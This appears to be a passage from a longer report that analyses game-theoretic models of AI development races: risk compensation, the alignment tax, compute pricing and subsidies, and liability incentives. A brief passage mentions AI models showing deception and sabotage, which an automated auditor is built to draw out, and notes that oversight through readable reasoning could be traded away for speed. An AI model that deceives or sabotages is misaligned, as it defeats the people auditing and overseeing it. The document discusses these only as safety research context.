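Enmity has a similar effect in the illustration. If racers regard a rival's safe victory as only 40% as bad as a disaster, the equilibrium risk is 17% instead of 33%. However, they then need a larger discovery before their risk falls any further, because they reach the boundary only when the risk per point drops to about 0.21%, compared with 0.42% at maximal enmity.

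The boundary is probably more reassuring over a few months, when a developer's chips and known methods limit what it can build, than over several years, when it can buy more chips and find better methods. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety discovery might encourage researchers to push the boundary outwards. Some risk compensation would then occur even among racers at the boundary, though likely less than among those far below it.

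### Partial offsets

A discovery is more likely to reduce risk if it removes a danger that does not depend on performance. Suppose each system in the illustration also carries a fixed 25% risk, on top of the 1% per point of performance. The racers then choose a performance of 25, and the total risk is 50%.

If a discovery eliminates the fixed risk, the total risk would be 25% at the old performance. But the racers raise their performance to 33, which brings the risk to 33% and cancels a third of the improvement. Modeling Cooperation lists two cases like this in which a discovery reduces risk: when the safety insight does not scale with performance, as here, and when it improves only the leader's safety.

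*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds offsets of roughly this size in its much more detailed scenario. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across the productivity increases in the paper, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

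In this scenario, safety research takes 5% of computing, so no lab can put more than 95% into capability research. This limit works much like the performance boundary. When safety research is twice as productive, the labs reach the limit, and the share of the gain they give back falls from about a third to 29%.

Less productive safety research can also make the labs go faster. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, they again go to the 95% limit because a month of delay adds too little safety to be worth it. Better safety research can therefore speed up a race or slow it down, depending on the starting point. These numbers illustrate a partial offset and do not estimate its size in the real industry.

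### When total risk rises

In principle, racers could respond to a safety discovery by taking so much extra risk that the race becomes more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation says this can happen only if the discovery applies at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines the winner. It considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

The effect of halving the risk per point depends on the rule for winning. In the illustration so far, a racer's chance of winning has depended on its share of total performance, so one extra point matters less as both racers improve. Suppose instead that a ten-point lead gives a 57% chance of winning, whether the racers are at 30 or 130. With no boundary, lowering the risk per point from 1% to 0.5% then raises performance from 33 to 133 and the risk of disaster from 33% to 67%. Even with the boundary at 80, the risk rises to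 40%.

Stafford and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way, in a preliminary draft about races between states. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait. A state that deploys its most capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without danger.

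In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the less capable version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most capable version's risk is below about 17%, both states deploy it at every stage. If its risk is above about 20%, they can instead wait while one of them leads, and deploy only the less capable version if the laggard catches up.

In the model with these settings, reducing the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16% raises the probability that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. If researchers reduce the risk to 5%, the probability of disaster is still slightly higher than it was originally.

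At an enmity of 0.6, the states hold back only at higher levels of risk, so there are fewer cases in which a safety improvement leads them to use something they would otherwise have avoided. As with the performance boundary, discoveries help most when racers are already taking the greatest risks they can.

The two accounts share three authors but give different impressions of how likely this reversal is. This is partly because the states choose among a few distinct versions, so a small change in risk can move them from restraint to full deployment. With a continuous choice, racers would usually adjust gradually. A reversal therefore seems most plausible when racers are holding back a particular system because they consider it too dangerous to use. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might then wait to share a safety advance until it is large, or make a weaker version safer so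 that states prefer it.

### When performance makes safety harder

Jensen and colleagues put the alignment tax into the production of safety itself. Each racer buys computing and divides it between safety, Xₛ, and performance, Xₚ. What it gets in return is

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

p = B · Xₚ^β

Here p is performance and s is safety, measured as the odds that the racer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 mean 75%. A and B set how productive the racer is, while α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing devoted to them. A racer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner receives 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and every racer loses d if somebody does.

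The exponent θ is the alignment-tax parameter. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the racer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, the same safety spending works equally well for a weak system and a strong one. If θ is negative, safety becomes easier to produce as performance rises.

The following figures set α and β to 0.5 and A and B to 1, and hold computing for safety at 100 units:

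| θ | Probability of no disaster at performance 10 | At performance 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 69% |
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| −0.5 | 97% | 98% |

Jensen and colleagues describe a low or negative θ as a case in which the tax is small or absent. They suggest this might happen when the market rewards only safe systems, such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but dangerous. They run the model at negative values of θ mainly to compare subsidies.

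A negative θ means that performance can raise safety, but this is not complementarity in the sense used here, because safety never raises performance in these equations. Performance, p, depends only on the computing used for it, so a racer with a fixed amount of computing always has to give up some performance to use more for safety, even if θ is zero.

When θ is negative, a racer can put so much into safety that it ends up with less of both safety and performance. If θ is −1 and the racer has 100 units to divide, the safest split is 50 units each, because a system that performs very badly is also hard to make safe. A sensible racer would therefore put no more than 50 units into safety, and from the even split onwards, any further gain in performance reduces safety. To represent the car example, the model would need a different equation for performance, one that includes s.

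### Dearer computing

A government or a large supplier might try to influence safety by changing the price of computing. Jensen and colleagues find that when racers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which means that performance grows faster than safety as spending increases.

To see why, suppose a racer multiplies all of its computing by the same factor c > 1. The extra computing for safety multiplies the odds of safety by c^α, but the extra performance makes safety harder to achieve and multiplies the odds by c^(−θβ). Together, these effects multiply the odds by c^(α − θβ), which lowers them if θ is above α/β.

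If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. With θ at 1.5, quadrupling the amount of computing lowers the probability of no disaster from 50% to 41%. With θ at 0.5, it raises the probability from 50% to 59%. A higher price makes racers buy less computing, which improves safety in the first case and harms it in the second. Racers also change how they split their computing when the price changes, but in the numerical results, whether safety improves or worsens still depends on whether θ is above or below the threshold.

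If safety will need an ever larger share of computing as systems improve, racers are safer with less computing. The argument for raising the price of computing is therefore a version of the argument for slowing AI down. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, makes this connection.

Nobody knows which side of the threshold AI development is on. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research has been done on how safety scales with computing than on how performance does. They mention an early finding that helpful models and harmless ones improve at similar rates as models grow, which would favour cheaper computing if it held generally.

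### Subsidies that backfire

A subsidy for a single racer works differently because it also changes how close the race is. If one racer's computing is cheap enough, its rivals can barely compete. The subsidized racer can then win without much effort on performance and spend heavily on safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy to any one racer brings the probability of disaster as close to zero as desired. This result assumes the racer values performance only as a way to win. A company that also wanted a more capable system for its own sake would keep working on performance even without close rivals.

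Smaller subsidies are riskier, even when they go to the more careful racer. The subsidy gives that racer an advantage, so its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful racer may not add enough safety to make up for this. If the subsidy goes to the less careful racer instead, that racer comes under less pressure and can add more safety, while its careful rival won't cut safety as much in response.

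Jensen and colleagues mostly call a racer careful if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and the rival believes that safety is almost trivially easy, subsidising the careful racer is the better choice. When their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the rival is sometimes safer. If the losers' systems can also cause a disaster, even a very large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that subsidising the careful racer is the better choice.

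In another version of the model, the careful racer expects a disaster to be worse. Subsidising the less careful racer is then better under many settings. This only compares giving the same discount to one racer or the other, and in some cases giving it to neither is best, so the result does not mean that carelessness deserves a reward.

Stafford and colleagues reach a related conclusion about races between states, which can be more dangerous when one state lags than when the two are tied. This can happen if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. A modest subsidy for the leader could create such a gap.

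*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. It suggests that subsidies with conditions, such as a discount for companies that pass a safety audit, are probably much better. That seems right, since a conditional subsidy pays for safety directly instead of relying on racers to use cheaper computing for it.

### How much depends on the form of the model

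Jensen and colleagues solved their model numerically for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tested, so their results are not theorems. They fairly describe the claims as robust observations about the model's behaviour, but their tests vary the parameters and mostly leave the equations unchanged.

Risk compensation can disappear entirely if the model's equations change. In the simple race model with the more general score c − τs, cutting safety by ε raises the score by τε, so the equilibrium condition becomes s = µ/(τen). Each racer then gives up τs = µ/(en) in performance, which does not depend on τ. If there are five racers and µ and e are both 1, halving τ from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of disaster from 80% to 60%. Each racer loses 0.2 points of score in both cases, so the entire benefit of the lower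 τ goes into safety.

The offset is zero here but complete in the illustration with two racers because racers respond to how much safety a little more caution would add. In the simple race model, a lower τ means that each point of score a racer gives up adds more safety than before. In the illustration, a lower risk per point means that each point of performance a racer gives up adds less. A discovery that makes a precaution more effective therefore encourages racers to use it, while one that makes fast development less dangerous in itself gives them less reason to slow down.

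A better method for testing systems before release might be the first kind of change, because it makes time spent testing more productive. A training method that automatically removes most dangerous behaviour is closer to the second. Some discoveries will bring about both kinds of change.

A developer may also not optimise in this way. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a common assumption that a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of a system's usefulness for safety and chooses the most efficient precautions, meaning those that give the most safety for the usefulness lost. If the amount it will sacrifice stays fixed, it ends up with more safety when each precaution takes away less usefulness. The simple race model happens to produce this behaviour. Redwood Research warns, however, that developers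 do not necessarily choose the most efficient precautions.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance adds more to the probability of winning. *Information in risky technology races*, a forum post about a related model, warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

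Evidence from outside AI would help to choose between these predictions. Modeling Cooperation says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefits of a safety technology without eliminating them, and mentions seat belts and bicycle helmets. It cites no studies and does not estimate how large the reduction is, so the comparison is only weak evidence that some of the benefit would survive in AI.

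Even a precise estimate of how much drivers compensate for seat belts might be too low for an AI race. A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt gains a few minutes and is still likely to be hurt in a crash. An AI developer who speeds up could gain a whole market, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Modeling Cooperation lists competition, harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation as factors that make compensation worse.

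In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, however, a higher risk of losing everything did not make participants significantly more careful. If people barely react to a higher risk, they may not react much to a lower one either, and a safety discovery would then keep most of its benefit. This is weak evidence, because a statistically insignificant difference could still be real, and online participants in a short game may behave differently from AI companies.

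A partial offset seems the most reasonable expectation for a discovery that lowers the tax without removing it, because zero and complete offsets both depend on special equations, and a rise in total risk needs further conditions. But the size of the offset is very uncertain, and it should be more uncertain for racers who are currently holding something back than for those already going as fast as they can.

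## What changes when safety improves performance

When a discovery lowers the alignment tax, developers may use part of the improvement to go faster. If the tax falls to zero or below, they no longer have a competitive reason to cut safety, and they may have a reason to add it.

In the more general score c − τs, the alignment tax τ can be zero or negative. With τ = −0.25, going from no safety to full safety adds a quarter of a point to a racer's score, whereas in the original model of Armstrong and colleagues it subtracts a full point. The calculations below are illustrations, not published results, and they assume that no racer knows anyone's capability, including its own.

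### If safety has no other cost

If safety costs a racer nothing apart from its effect on the score, the equilibrium for a positive τ is the one already given for this score:

s = µ/(τen), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ = 1, e = 1 and five racers, safety reaches its maximum once τ falls to 0.2, so racers may choose full safety even though it still reduces their performance somewhat. With two racers, this happens once τ falls to 0.5, and with 100 racers, only once it falls to 0.01.

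Small differences between racers matter less in the simple race model than in the race game of Han and colleagues. In that game, the faster racer always takes the whole prize, so a speed advantage of 1% is enough for unsafe development to spread. In the simple race model, chance differences in capability usually outweigh a small difference in safety.

Only the ratio τ/µ matters in this formula, so halving τ has the same effect as doubling µ. This fits well with Bova and colleagues' interpretation of µ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. But µ is always positive, and even a very large µ only makes the slowdown from safety unimportant. Safety therefore never helps a racer win in the original model.

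If τ is zero or negative, everyone chooses full safety regardless of the number of racers, their enmity, µ, or what they know about each other's capabilities. This result depends on safety having no drawbacks in any other respect, which is hardly realistic.

### If every racer pays for safety

Safety work also takes money, staff and computing. Suppose every racer pays ks²/2 for its safety level s, whether it wins or loses. The cost rises with the square of s because the last precautions are usually harder than the first. It is in the same units as the payoffs, so when k = 1, full safety costs half the value of a safe victory.

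Adding a little safety now has three effects on a racer's payoff, per unit of safety added:

- It changes the expected gain from winning by −τse/µ, which is positive if τ is negative.
- It makes the racer's own victory safer, which is worth 1/n.
- It costs an extra ks.

At the equilibrium these add up to zero, so

s = 1/[n(k + τe/µ)]

as long as k is large enough to keep this below 1. The table sets k and µ to 1:

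| τ | Enmity e | Racers n | Safety s | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.13 | 87% |
| −0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| −0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| −0.25 | 1 | 5 | 0.27 | 73% |

Enmity has opposite effects on safety in the two halves of the table. A racer that hates losing puts more effort into whatever helps it win, so it cuts safety when safety lowers its score and adds more when safety raises its score.

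The effect of µ also reverses. With τ = −0.25 and two racers at maximal enmity, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers safety from 0.67 to 0.57. When capabilities are far apart, a small improvement in score seldom changes who wins, so racers have less reason to raise their scores through safety.

Adding racers still makes the race more dangerous. Each racer pays the full cost of its precautions, but those precautions prevent a disaster only if that racer wins, which happens half the time with two racers and a fifth of the time with five. Extra racers add danger even when there is no tradeoff between safety and performance. At τ = 0, going from two racers to five lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.2.

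Racers can also invest too little in safety when there is no tradeoff between safety and performance. In this model, two racers with zero enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, whatever the value of τ, and receive a payoff of 0.375. Each would receive 0.5 if both chose full safety. Each benefits from the other's precautions, so each leaves part of the work to the other. Economists call this free riding, and it would remain even if safety improved performance.

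### If only the winner pays

A developer incurs some safety costs only after it has won the race. For example, only a company that releases a system has the expense of monitoring its use and restricting what customers may do with it.

Suppose, then, that only the winner pays ks²/2. Winning instead of losing is now worth es − ks²/2, and the equilibrium condition is

−(τ/µ)(es − ks²/2) + (1 − ks)/n = 0.

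The first term is the effect of safety on the chance of winning, and the second is its effect on the value of winning. As the number of racers grows, each wins less often, so the second term shrinks while the first does not. Whatever helps a racer win therefore carries more weight when there are more racers.

With k = 2, µ = 1 and e = 1, the results are:

| Racers n | Safety at τ = 0.25 | Safety at τ = 0 | Safety at τ = −0.25 |
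| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

When safety raises the score, increasing the number of racers from two to five now lowers the probability of disaster from 44% to 36%. With 20 racers, safety would be 0.84.

In this version the racers choose more safety than they would if they could agree on a common level. Their combined payoff is highest at a safety level of 0.5, but each adds more in order to win. As the field grows, safety approaches the level at which providing it uses up the full value of winning. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the reverse, in which companies might cut responsible development until winning is barely worthwhile. People outside the race would probably welcome the extra safety, since they share the danger and give up none of their own payoff to reduce it.

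The reversal also requires enmity above 0.5. Below that, a racer would rather leave both the win and the burden of precautions to a rival. With zero enmity and τ = −0.25, going from two racers to five lowers safety from 0.45 to 0.40.

### Which predictions reverse

The table compares the simple race model's predictions with those of all three versions, at values of τ where safety does not lower the score.

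| Prediction at τ = 1 | τ zero or below, no other cost | τ below zero, every racer pays | τ below zero, only the winner pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More enmity raises the risk | No effect | Reversed | Reversed |
| More racers raise the risk | No effect | Survives | Reversed if enmity is above 0.5 |
| A lower µ raises the risk | No effect | Reversed | Reversed if enmity is above 0.5 |

The prediction about enmity depends most on the tradeoff between safety and performance. The prediction about the number of racers depends less on that tradeoff, because it also depends on who pays for safety and when. Most developers spend a good deal on safety before they know who will win, so the version in which every racer pays is probably closer to reality. In that version, a government would still have a reason to want fewer competitors even if safety helped developers win.

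Hostility between racers may still be undesirable when τ is negative, because it makes it harder to agree on common rules or share safety discoveries, and the model includes neither. In the model, τ is also the same at every level of safety, so the last precaution helps a racer as much as the first.

### What published models have shown

No published model of an AI race appears to prove that competition raises safety when safety improves performance. Some papers state that their results depend on safety reducing performance, but do not work out the opposite case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, treats the contest between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. The paper concludes that competition drives alignment down to the lowest viable level if alignment slows the growth of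 capability. This conclusion does not follow if alignment speeds up that growth.

Jensen and colleagues find a partial reversal in their numerical results. Their parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. They consider two racers, one of which is better at turning computing into performance, and ask which one a government should subsidise.

If θ is high, subsidizing the more productive racer is better for safety, because a larger lead puts that racer under less pressure. If θ is low and every racer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive racer does more harm than subsidizing the less productive one. Both racers are then willing to invest in safety even when they are close together, and a wider gap would push the less productive one to cut corners on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive racer does more harm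 only when θ is below −1.

A close race can thus be safer than an uneven one if the tradeoff is weak enough, which contradicts the usual prediction. But this result is numerical, and safety still never raises performance in these equations.

The nearest theorem comes from a model of an ordinary market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, several companies build competing products on one provider's language model. The model reduces a company's production costs, but it also causes accidents such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which bring penalties and damage to the company's reputation. More training data for safety makes these accidents rarer. A company's cost per unit is

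a + b/N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β describes how quickly the errors fall as data is added.

When safety improves performance, it lowers a company's costs, which lets the company take sales from its rivals. The paper proves that competing companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because part of each company's return comes from sales taken from rivals, which add nothing to that total.

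The effect can be fairly large. Suppose β is 1 and the companies' products are moderately similar, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the companies add to the provider's safety training, the formulas imply that each of two competitors uses about 15% more safety data than would be best for industry profits. With five competitors, the excess is about 53%.

However, each company in the five-company market uses about 17% less safety data than each company in the two-company market. More competition lowers companies' profits, which weakens their incentive to invest in protecting those profits. So competing companies choose more safety than they would if they decided jointly, but each additional competitor lowers it. Only the first result supports the idea that rivalry favours safety.

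Unlike the companies it supplies, the provider invests more in safety as the number of companies grows, because its safety training benefits all of them at once. With enough customers, it may do so much that they stop adding safety data of their own. As a result, total safety falls as the first few companies enter, then rises once there are many. Even so, the provider may invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees.

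These results depend on strong assumptions. The paper assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful, on the grounds that companies have chosen the best balance between safety and usefulness and the data only helps them reach it. It also assumes that access to the language model cannot drive competitors out of the market, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The theorem is good evidence that competition can encourage safety against everyday errors, but it provides little evidence about a race in which one racer takes nearly everything and a single mistake can harm everyone.

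*AI Has Been a Race to the Bottom Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues more broadly, without a formal model, that the pressure to release new AI models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Its example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through long, realistic conversations to draw out deception, sabotage and other unwanted behaviour.

Such a tool shows that developers have a use for finding these faults. But a company could also use faster audits to release more capable systems sooner, so the tool does not show that competition has made developers' systems safer overall.

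### Milder predictions that keep the tradeoff

A race can also be less dangerous than the simple race model suggests, even if safety slows racers down. A LessWrong post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, examines when a racer should move resources from safety to capability. It begins with two equally resourced racers, where whichever puts more into capability is certain to win. A racer slightly behind can then turn certain defeat into certain victory by moving a tiny amount from safety to capability. The added danger is small compared with the gain, so the racers keep cutting safety to overtake each other.

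The post then makes the chance of winning change gradually with spending. A racer should now move resources to capability only if

(relative fall in the chance that its own system is safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

"Relative" means as a share of the current value. The loss on the right is a share of what the racer can expect if it wins, and it equals the enmity e when both racers are equally safe. Suppose a small cut in safety makes a racer's system 1% less likely to be safe and the racer 2% more likely to win, both in relative terms. The left-hand side is then 0.5, so the cut is worthwhile only if enmity is above 0.5.

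This condition is consistent with the simple race model. In relative terms, a cut of ε lowers the chance of a safe system by ε/s and raises the chance of winning by nτε/µ, so their ratio is µ/(nτs). Setting that equal to e gives s = µ/(τen) again. The post shows that the pressure to cut safety depends on how steeply the chance of winning rises, and that all-or-nothing contests make this pressure look stronger than it may be.

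One commenter argued that such sudden jumps mostly don't exist, since nobody knows who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. Another argued that the main problem is that racers gain resources and power in each of many rounds for being slightly more capable. That seems to better describe companies that have to raise money on the strength of their latest system. It also means that a gradual contest can still put strong pressure on developers.

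A racer's incentive to cut safety also depends on how safe its rival is. If the rival's system is so safe that the racer values the rival's victory at least as much as its own, the racer has no reason to cut safety. A reckless rival can give it one, as a corrected example in the comments shows. The racer in that example cares only whether the winning system is safe, not who wins. Its rival is less safe and more likely to win, and the racer could raise its own chance of winning to one half by cutting safety to the rival's level. If its chance of winning rises at a constant rate as its safety falls, the racer should cut safety until that chance reaches one in four. A tradeoff between safety and performance can therefore make a racer cut safety even when it has no enmity toward its rival.

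*AI races*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes a stronger claim. According to an AI-generated abstract, it uses a simple model with few assumptions to argue that companies are unlikely to end up at an equilibrium with very low safety. They would all prefer other arrangements, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out, or an enforceable agreement on one part of the work, for example publishing safety research.

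In the simple race model, drawing lots would improve both racers' expected payoffs, but the loser would then have a reason to break the agreement. With µ = 1 and maximal enmity, two racers each have an expected payoff of 0.25 at the equilibrium. If they tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the remaining racer could choose full safety, so each would expect 0.5 before the toss. After the toss, however, the loser expects nothing if it keeps the agreement, but about 0.54 if it races against its fully safe rival with a safety level of 0.82.

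A leader may also be able to use safety to discourage its rival from racing. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, models two racers who divide their output between consumption, safety and computing. The leader chooses first, and can deter its rival by spending more on computing, which makes the lead harder to overtake, or on safety, which makes losing more acceptable to the rival. Safety spending therefore helps the leader win without improving its system's performance.

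In Currie's numerical results, the leader can spend more on safety than a planner acting for everybody would, yet the risk is still higher and AGI arrives sooner. Safety research in this model requires both money and time, and a faster race leaves less time for the spending to reduce risk. A developer's safety spending is therefore a poor guide to how safe the race is.

In a simpler model in the same thesis, a larger lead can make survival much more likely. The racers choose how intensively to use AI, and each unit of use brings 10% more growth and a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the loser receives 30% less consumption than the winner, the leader needs an advantage of about 3.6 units to choose the socially best level of use and still win. The probability of survival is then about 67%. With half that advantage, it falls to about 25%, because the leader has to use far more AI to deter its rival.

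Fudenberg and Koh also find that tied racers both pause while they are only slightly above the safety threshold, but race once they are far enough beyond it. All these arguments are reasons to expect somewhat less danger than the simple race model predicts. None of them makes safety itself an advantage, so stronger pressure to win can still reduce safety.

### Where the help runs out

Precautions that improve performance at first may reduce it when taken further. For example, training a system not to invent facts makes it more useful, but a system that answers only when it is certain would be of little use to most people. τ may therefore be negative at low levels of safety and positive at high levels.

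The performance-maximising level of safety is the point at which it changes sign. To see how a race behaves around that point, replace the score with

score = c + s − s².

Safety now raises the score up to s = 0.5 and lowers it after that, until a fully safe system scores no better than one without any precautions. If safety has no other cost, the equilibrium condition is s(2s − 1) = µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, it gives the following results:

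| Racers n | Safety in the simple race model | Safety when the score peaks at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Competition still lowers safety, but only towards 0.5, the level that maximises performance. A racer that cut its safety below 0.5 would lose score as well as take more risk. Above that level, racers still compete by cutting safety, and they do so more intensely as their number grows. If reliably preventing a disaster required a safety level of 0.9, none of these races would reach it.

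When safety costs money, racers may not reach even the performance-maximising level, because additional safety near that level adds almost nothing to the score but costs no less. If every racer also pays ks²/2 with k = 1, safety is 0.5 with two racers and 0.32 with five.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* reaches a similar conclusion in more general terms. If companies can move resources freely between parts of development, we should not expect them to invest in responsible development once another use of the money brings a higher return. For example, even if spending another million dollars on safety would improve a company's competitive position, the company may well buy more chips instead if they would improve it more.

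As technology changes, a feature that makes a system safer can go from improving its performance to reducing it, or the reverse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps them perform better, and people can oversee them more easily by reading the reasoning, so legible reasoning may currently improve both safety and performance. If developers found a faster way for models to reason that people could not read, keeping the reasoning legible would mean giving up that speed. The paper recommends measuring such tradeoffs in conditions as close as possible to real use.

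The answer also depends on what counts as performance. The same paper points out that safety is an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent, but it uses "performance" more narrowly to mean qualities such as cost, speed or reasoning ability. A precaution that slows a system's replies could lower its score on a speed test but make it more attractive to a bank. Whether the precaution helps the developer depends on whether developers are competing for test results or for customers.

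Jensen and colleagues also qualify their example of self-driving cars, where the alignment tax may be small or absent. Once the car exists, its maker still has to decide whether to allow self-driving only on motorways or also on city streets. Allowing it in the city makes the car more useful but harder to keep safe. A company might therefore gain from safety while developing a product and still face a tradeoff when deciding how widely people may use it.

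## Accidents, reputation and liability as rewards for safety

A precaution can be worth taking even if it slows a racer down and doesn't improve the product. After an accident short of catastrophe, a racer may lose customers, face lawsuits or lose its permission to operate, and expecting these consequences gives it a reason to prevent accidents. The alignment tax τ is still positive, but the racer accepts a lower chance of winning in return for a smaller expected loss from accidents.

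The strength of this incentive depends on the internalised loss, the part of an accident's harm that falls on the racer who caused it. Customers, bystanders and rivals bear the rest.

### When skipping a precaution pays

A racer that cares only about its own payoff gains from skipping a precaution if

(added chance of winning) × (prize) > (added probability of an accident) × (internalised loss).

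Suppose the prize is worth 100, and skipping a precaution raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the chance of an accident by 10. Skipping then brings an expected gain of 5. If the racer would lose 20 in an accident, skipping adds 2 to its expected loss, so it skips the precaution. If it would lose 60, skipping adds 6, so it keeps the precaution, and it breaks even at a loss of 50.

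The break-even loss rises in proportion to the prize. If the prize grew to 200, the racer would have to stand to lose more than 100 in an accident to be deterred, so a penalty that works today may stop working as the market grows. The break-even loss also depends on how much a head start is worth. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and face clearer regulation, and that these advantages may outweigh those of going first. If skipping the precaution added only 1 percentage point to the chance of winning, even the loss of 20 would deter the racer.

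The simple race model can include such a loss. Suppose a winner whose project ends in disaster has to pay an amount L, measured in units of a safe victory, on top of losing the value of its project. Cutting safety by ε now carries an expected cost of ε(1 + L)/n, and winning instead of losing is worth se − (1 − s)L. At the equilibrium,

s = [L + (1 + L)µ/n]/(e + L), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ and e both at 1, this reduces to s = 1/n + L/(1 + L). The probability of disaster is then:

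| Penalty L | Two racers | Five racers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 47% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |

In this illustration, full safety still lowers a racer's score by a whole point, but a penalty half as large as the prize cuts the risk substantially. However, a disaster as large as the one in the simple race model may leave nobody able to collect the penalty, so the calculation fits smaller accidents better.

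### Where the loss comes from

Economists have long argued that ordinary markets reward safe products. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, customers pay less for a product they believe to be dangerous, or don't buy it at all. The company also damages its reputation and may face litigation or burdensome new regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should take these consequences into account.

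This works well only if companies know how safe their products are and customers can find out and act on it. Both are likely to be harder with AI, according to the paper. Even specialists find it difficult to explain a neural network's decisions. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex machine-learning model for themselves, and they won't pay more for a safe system if they can't tell it from an unsafe one.

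Even if customers were well informed, their choices would not protect bystanders. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in which car the owner bought. Buyers of facial recognition may themselves want to misuse it, so a company could lose sales by adding safeguards and face no penalty for leaving them out. Microsoft called for regulation requiring every company to include such safeguards.

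Reputation is also a weaker incentive for safety if the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident. Suppose an accident costs an industry of three companies 60 in lost business, spread evenly. The company that caused it loses only 20, which in the example above is too little to deter it. If its customers move to safer rivals instead, it loses the full 60 and its rivals gain. The incentive is therefore stronger when customers can tell the companies apart.

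*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* assumes that companies care only about profit, which it acknowledges is a worst case. Employees, managers and investors may also want to avoid harming people, which would make a company more careful than the condition implies. The paper also cites evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is more complicated than the standard account suggests.

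### Harms that come late, leave no trace or exceed what a company can pay

The loss of 60 deters the racer only if the racer expects to pay all of it, and soon. Three changes to the example each make skipping the precaution profitable again:

- The company expects to pay in ten years and discounts future costs at 10% a year. The loss is worth about 23 today, so the expected cost falls from 6 to 2.3.
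- There is only an even chance that anyone will trace the harm to the company. The expected cost falls to 3. To deter the company, the chance would have to be above 83%.
- The harm is 1,000 instead of 60, but the company has only 40 to pay with. The expected cost is 4, although the accident is far worse.

Some harms from AI will probably appear late and be hard to trace. Kolt (2024) gives the examples of automated systems that manipulate what people read, distort a society's values or destabilise its political institutions. Such harms could build up from small contributions by many systems, and no single victim would have a strong case against any one developer. Kolt concludes that developers do not bear these harms and have limited reason to install adequate safeguards.

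A court may be unable to tell whether a developer was careless, even when the harm is clear. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures, testing and internal decisions for outsiders to verify their claims or establish who is liable. They propose a system of safety documentation that draws on liability rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Better records would raise the chance, in the condition above, that a company pays for its accidents.

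Liability law deters too little when an accident could cause more harm than the company is worth. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls this the judgment-proof problem. A company that already stands to lose everything it owns would pay no more for a worse accident. The victims bear the rest of the loss, so they are compensated too little. The law also deters a small developer less than a large one if both could cause the same damage.

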